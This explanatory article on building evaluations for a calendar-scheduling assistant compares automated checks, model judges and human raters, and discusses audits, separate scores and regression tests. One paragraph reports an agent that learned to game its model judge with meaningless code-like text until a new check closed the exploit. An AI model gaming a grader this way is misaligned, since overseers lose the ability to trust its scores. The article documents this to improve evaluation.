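| Asks when the request is ambiguous | A program checks that nothing changed before the user answered, and a model judge identifies the question | One reading is much likelier than the others, so asking may be needless |
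| Courteous | People accept or reject the reply and can add a comment | Every reply in a random sample, and any reply that a user complains about |
| Not too long | A program counts words, with a limit of 60 | The reply is over the limit but reports a problem, such as a clash |

A person also grades a random sample of all trials, including trials to which nothing in the last column applies. The judge can answer "unknown" because Anthropic advises letting model judges decline to give a verdict when they lack information, so that they don't invent one.

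The row on ambiguity follows Boone's account of the practice at Clockwise. The company wanted its assistant to ask for clarification when a name matched several people, and it had people score the more ambiguous requests. Clockwise closed in March 2026, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce recuits team behind calendar app Clockwise into Agentforce*.

A test writer can settle some of these cases in the request. In Gaia2, the simulated smartphone benchmark, one user wants a yoga session at 6 pm on six consecutive days and tells the agent to ask about any conflicts. Froger and colleagues include such instructions because users differ in how often they want an agent to interrupt them. The instruction makes the test fair, but the test then can't show whether the agent would have asked without being told to.

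Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, groups its tests under three headings: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". These headings would also suit this plan. For the scheduling assistant, leaving other entries alone belongs under the first heading, courtesy and length under the third, and the other three requirements under the second. Anthropic reports that Descript began with manual grading and moved to model judges, which apply the product team's criteria and which people periodically recalibrate. Anthropic gives no figures, so this example isn't evidence that the arrangement works.

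### Checks before ratings

Suppose the assistant completes 1,000 trials and 850 pass every automatic check. The developer asks people to rate the courtesy of 60 replies chosen at random from those 850. Without the checks, raters would spend part of their time judging the tone of messages about meetings booked at the wrong hour. They might also accept some of those bookings because the message was pleasant.

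Programs should also come before model judges wherever a program can check the facts directly. *OpenComputer* (2026) had people grade an agent's work on 120 computer tasks, then graded the same work with a program and with a model judge, using the same checklist. The program's verdict matched the human one on 113 tasks, and the judge's matched on 95. The judge inferred what had happened from partial evidence, such as the visible part of a terminal window, while the program read the application's exact state. These results are for the final version of the program, and a first draft would probably do worse.

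Gaia2's grader works in a similar order. It first counts how often the agent used each tool that changes something, and rejects the run if the counts differ from those in the reference solution. It calls a model judge only for runs that pass this check. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) used a version of this grader that called the judge fewer times, taking one verdict instead of three votes. It also recorded the judge's technical failures separately from its verdicts. If the scheduling developer counted a judge's timeout as a fail, the assistant would seem to get worse whenever the judge's server was busy.

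If raters see only the replies that pass, the courtesy score will miss an assistant that is polite when it books a meeting and curt when it can't. Rating only those replies can also distort a comparison between versions. If the new version handles more of the difficult requests, more of its rated replies will contain bad news or awkward questions. The developer should compare courtesy on requests that both versions passed, and look for rudeness in the failed trials separately.

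### Auditing both passes and fails

To find out how often the automatic verdicts are wrong, an office manager grades 60 of the 850 passes and 40 of the 150 fails, without seeing the verdicts. The 60 passes can be the ones that people already rate for courtesy. Suppose the manager rejects 6 of the passes and accepts 10 of the fails. The estimated share of good trials is

0.85 × (54/60) + 0.15 × (10/40) ≈ 0.80,

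with a margin of error of about 7 points. The checks alone reported 85 per cent. Pooling the manager's 100 verdicts without these weights would give 64 per cent. With the weights, the developer can also use the verdicts to correct later scores for the checks' error rates.

Checking only the fails can only raise the score, as in the regrading of CORE-Bench, and checking only the passes can only lower it. Without an audit, the score can be badly wrong in either direction. *PROBE* (2026), which tests whether agents comply with policies, compared a model judge with people on 207 cases. The judge reported violations in 77 per cent of them and the people in 20 per cent. Of the 159 violations the judge reported, 121 were false. The human graders disagreed with one another only once, so the policies weren't especially hard to interpret.

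Companies that run agents use a similar mix of targeted and random review. In the case studies for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), every team with a model judge also used human reviewers. The judge rated its confidence in each response, and experts read the low-confidence cases. Some teams also had people check a random share of the high-confidence cases, without which they would miss the errors the judge made with high confidence.

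Someone should also read the transcripts when results are unexpected. Clockwise predicted which tests its system would pass and fail, and treated any wrong prediction as a gap in its own understanding of the system. If the scheduling assistant has failed every test involving two people named John for months and suddenly passes them all, the developer should read a few transcripts before concluding that it has improved.

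### Turning complaints into checks

Suppose several raters comment that invitations have no title. The developer should first tell the assistant to add one. *AI Evals*, a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach evaluation to engineers and product managers, advises automating checks only for failures that persist after such a fix. Many failures involve preferences that nobody had told the model about. If untitled invitations keep appearing, the developer can add an automated check that the title is not blank.

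Unless the developer turns a fault that raters find into an automated check, raters have to find it again in every round, and it may return unnoticed once they stop looking for it. Some complaints can't be written as a program. If raters dislike the title "mtg P", for example, a rule against short titles would also reject a clear one like "Lunch". The developer could instead ask a model judge a narrow question, such as whether a guest could tell from the title what the meeting is about, or leave the matter to human raters.

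Froger and colleagues added a check in this way after training an agent on their grader's verdicts. The agent learned to fill its final message with text that looked like complicated code. The message answered nothing, but its complexity led the model judge to accept it. The new check covered the style of the message and stopped the exploit. The original grader had no such check because nobody had expected an agent to write to a user like that.

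### Revising a check that people overturn

Raters will also find checks that are too strict. Suppose a 75-word reply fails the length limit because it explains that Priya is busy at 3:30 and offers two other times, but the office manager thinks the length is right. If the developer keeps the limit, the team may shorten such replies until they no longer offer other times.

One overturned verdict may be the manager's mistake, so a second person should read the case before anyone changes the rule. If the two agree, the developer might allow 100 words when the reply reports a clash. The new rule then needs its own test. Froger and colleagues tested their grader by altering correct solutions in ways they knew would either keep them correct or make them wrong, and confirmed that its verdicts changed only when they should. They warn that this method catches only behaviour the tester has anticipated,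 so they also compared the grader with 450 hand-labelled runs.

The developer should also apply the new rule to stored trials from earlier versions of the assistant. Otherwise, the pass rate will rise when the rule changes, and the team may mistake the rise for progress.

### Separate scores

A single combined score can hide a serious fault. Suppose one version of an assistant books meetings at the right time in 99 per cent of trials and is courteous in 70 per cent, while another scores 84 and 85 per cent. Both average 84.5, but most users would prefer the first version because the second gets about one meeting in six wrong.

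Separate questions can also make a model judge more accurate. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), which tests voice agents on simulated calls, compared a program's verdicts with those of a judge that assessed requirements written in prose. They agreed on 76 of 88 calls. When the judge instead received a list of explicit checks, each with the relevant evidence, they agreed on 85. The program may be wrong about some calls, but the judge's known errors included overlooking a clause and giving a verdict that contradicted the evidence it had quoted.

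Managers often want a single number anyway. *AI Evals* suggests reporting the share of trials that pass every check, with the separate rates still available. This share falls quickly as requirements are added. If the assistant meets each of the six requirements 95 per cent of the time, independently, only 74 per cent of trials pass them all. Since people rate courtesy on only a sample of replies, the share that meets all six is known only for that sample. The guide also suggests grouping requirements by how serious a failure is. The scheduling developer could let failures on the first four requirements in the plan block a release, and report courtesy and length separately.

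### From reading transcripts to regression tests

Before launch, the developer doesn't yet know what tends to go wrong, so most of the work is reading transcripts. *AI Evals* recommends a varied pool of about 100, with an expert reading at least 30 before a model suggests any faults. The expert keeps reading until new transcripts show no new kinds of failure.

The test calendars also need to resemble real ones. Clockwise found that its invented calendars were too tidy, with evenly spread events and sensible meeting patterns. Real calendars have unexplained gaps, provisional bookings that nobody confirms, and weekly meetings that drift across time zones. The company switched to anonymised data from its own product, although its users cared more than most people about organising their time.

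Once the developer knows the common failures, the developer can turn them into tests of what the assistant can do. Anthropic calls these capability evaluations and recommends starting with tasks that the agent mostly fails, since these leave room for improvement. For the scheduling assistant, one such task might be finding a time for six people in four time zones. As the pass rate approaches 100 per cent, Anthropic moves the tasks to a regression suite, which tests whether the agent can still do what it used to do. A fall in that score suggests that a recent change broke something. Descript runs a separate suite for each purpose.

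*AI Evals* is more willing to retire a test that everything passes, or to run it less often, because such a test provides little new information. The two positions are compatible if the decision depends on the cost of the test. Checking the start time is cheap, so the developer can do it after every change to the assistant. An expensive judge that has found no discourtesy for six months could run only before a release.

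After launch, users will find faults that the tests missed. In March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems at first. Anthropic eventually traced them to three changes. One introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning if a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. A developer of a scheduling assistant who received a complaint like this could add a test in which the user comes back the next morning and asks to move Priya's meeting.

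### Should checks or expert review come first?

Anthropic's default is to grade with programs where possible, model judges where necessary, and people sparingly, for additional validation. It also recommends writing tests for a planned ability before the agent has it. Two engineers can read the same specification and expect different behaviour in an unusual case, and they have to settle the question to write a test. A team that already has tests can also assess a new model in days rather than the weeks it may need without them.

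Others start from expert review. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, describe error analysis as the most important activity in evaluation. An expert reads transcripts, writes down what is wrong and groups the notes into types of failure. *AI Evals* generally advises against writing evaluators before building a feature, because a language model can fail in too many ways for anyone to predict. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, lists writing a rubric before looking at any data as a common mistake.

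*Who Validates the Validators?* supports this view. Five of the nine developers it studied wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output. Shankar led that study, so it isn't independent support, and *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* cautions that such changes may only reflect the examples at hand. Expert review also takes a lot of time. Husain and Shankar say that error analysis and evaluation took 60 to 80 per cent of development time in their projects.

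Current practice is closer to their advice. Of the 31 teams that described their evaluation methods for *Measuring Agents in Production*, 74 per cent used human review, 52 per cent model judges and 42 per cent rule-based checks. Interviews in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) suggest that the use of human review is partly reluctant, because practitioners wanted automated evaluation but still relied heavily on human judgement. Many of these teams also work on tasks that are harder to check than a calendar entry. An insurer, for example, may learn of its agent's mistake only after losing money or delaying a patient's approval.

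The two camps disagree less about the scheduling assistant than their slogans suggest. Husain and Shankar make an exception for constraints where it is clear in advance what counts as success, and they recommend using a program to test whether an assistant has saved exactly one correct contact. Anthropic tells teams to read transcripts regularly and to build their first tests from real failures. The developer can therefore write the checks for the time and other entries before launch, because their requirements are already clear, and wait for real transcripts before writing a rubric for courtesy.

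A more serious objection to starting with checks is that teams improve whatever is easiest to check. The scheduling team could see word counts for 1,000 replies every night but courtesy ratings for only 60 a month. After a few weeks of adjusting the assistant's instructions, the replies might average 25 words and no longer mention that Priya is in another time zone. One of the changes behind the complaints about Claude Code was an instruction to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. It caused no decline in the evaluations Anthropic had chosen to run over several weeks. When Anthropic later ran a broader set, one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop, and the company withdrew the instruction.

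Expert review doesn't remove this risk. *AI Evals* recommends that most companies let one expert set the standard, and a team could just as easily tune an assistant to that person's taste. Under either default, the developer can keep some requests out of tuning and have people rate the assistant's replies to them before each release. It can then hold back any version whose ratings fall while its automatic scores rise.
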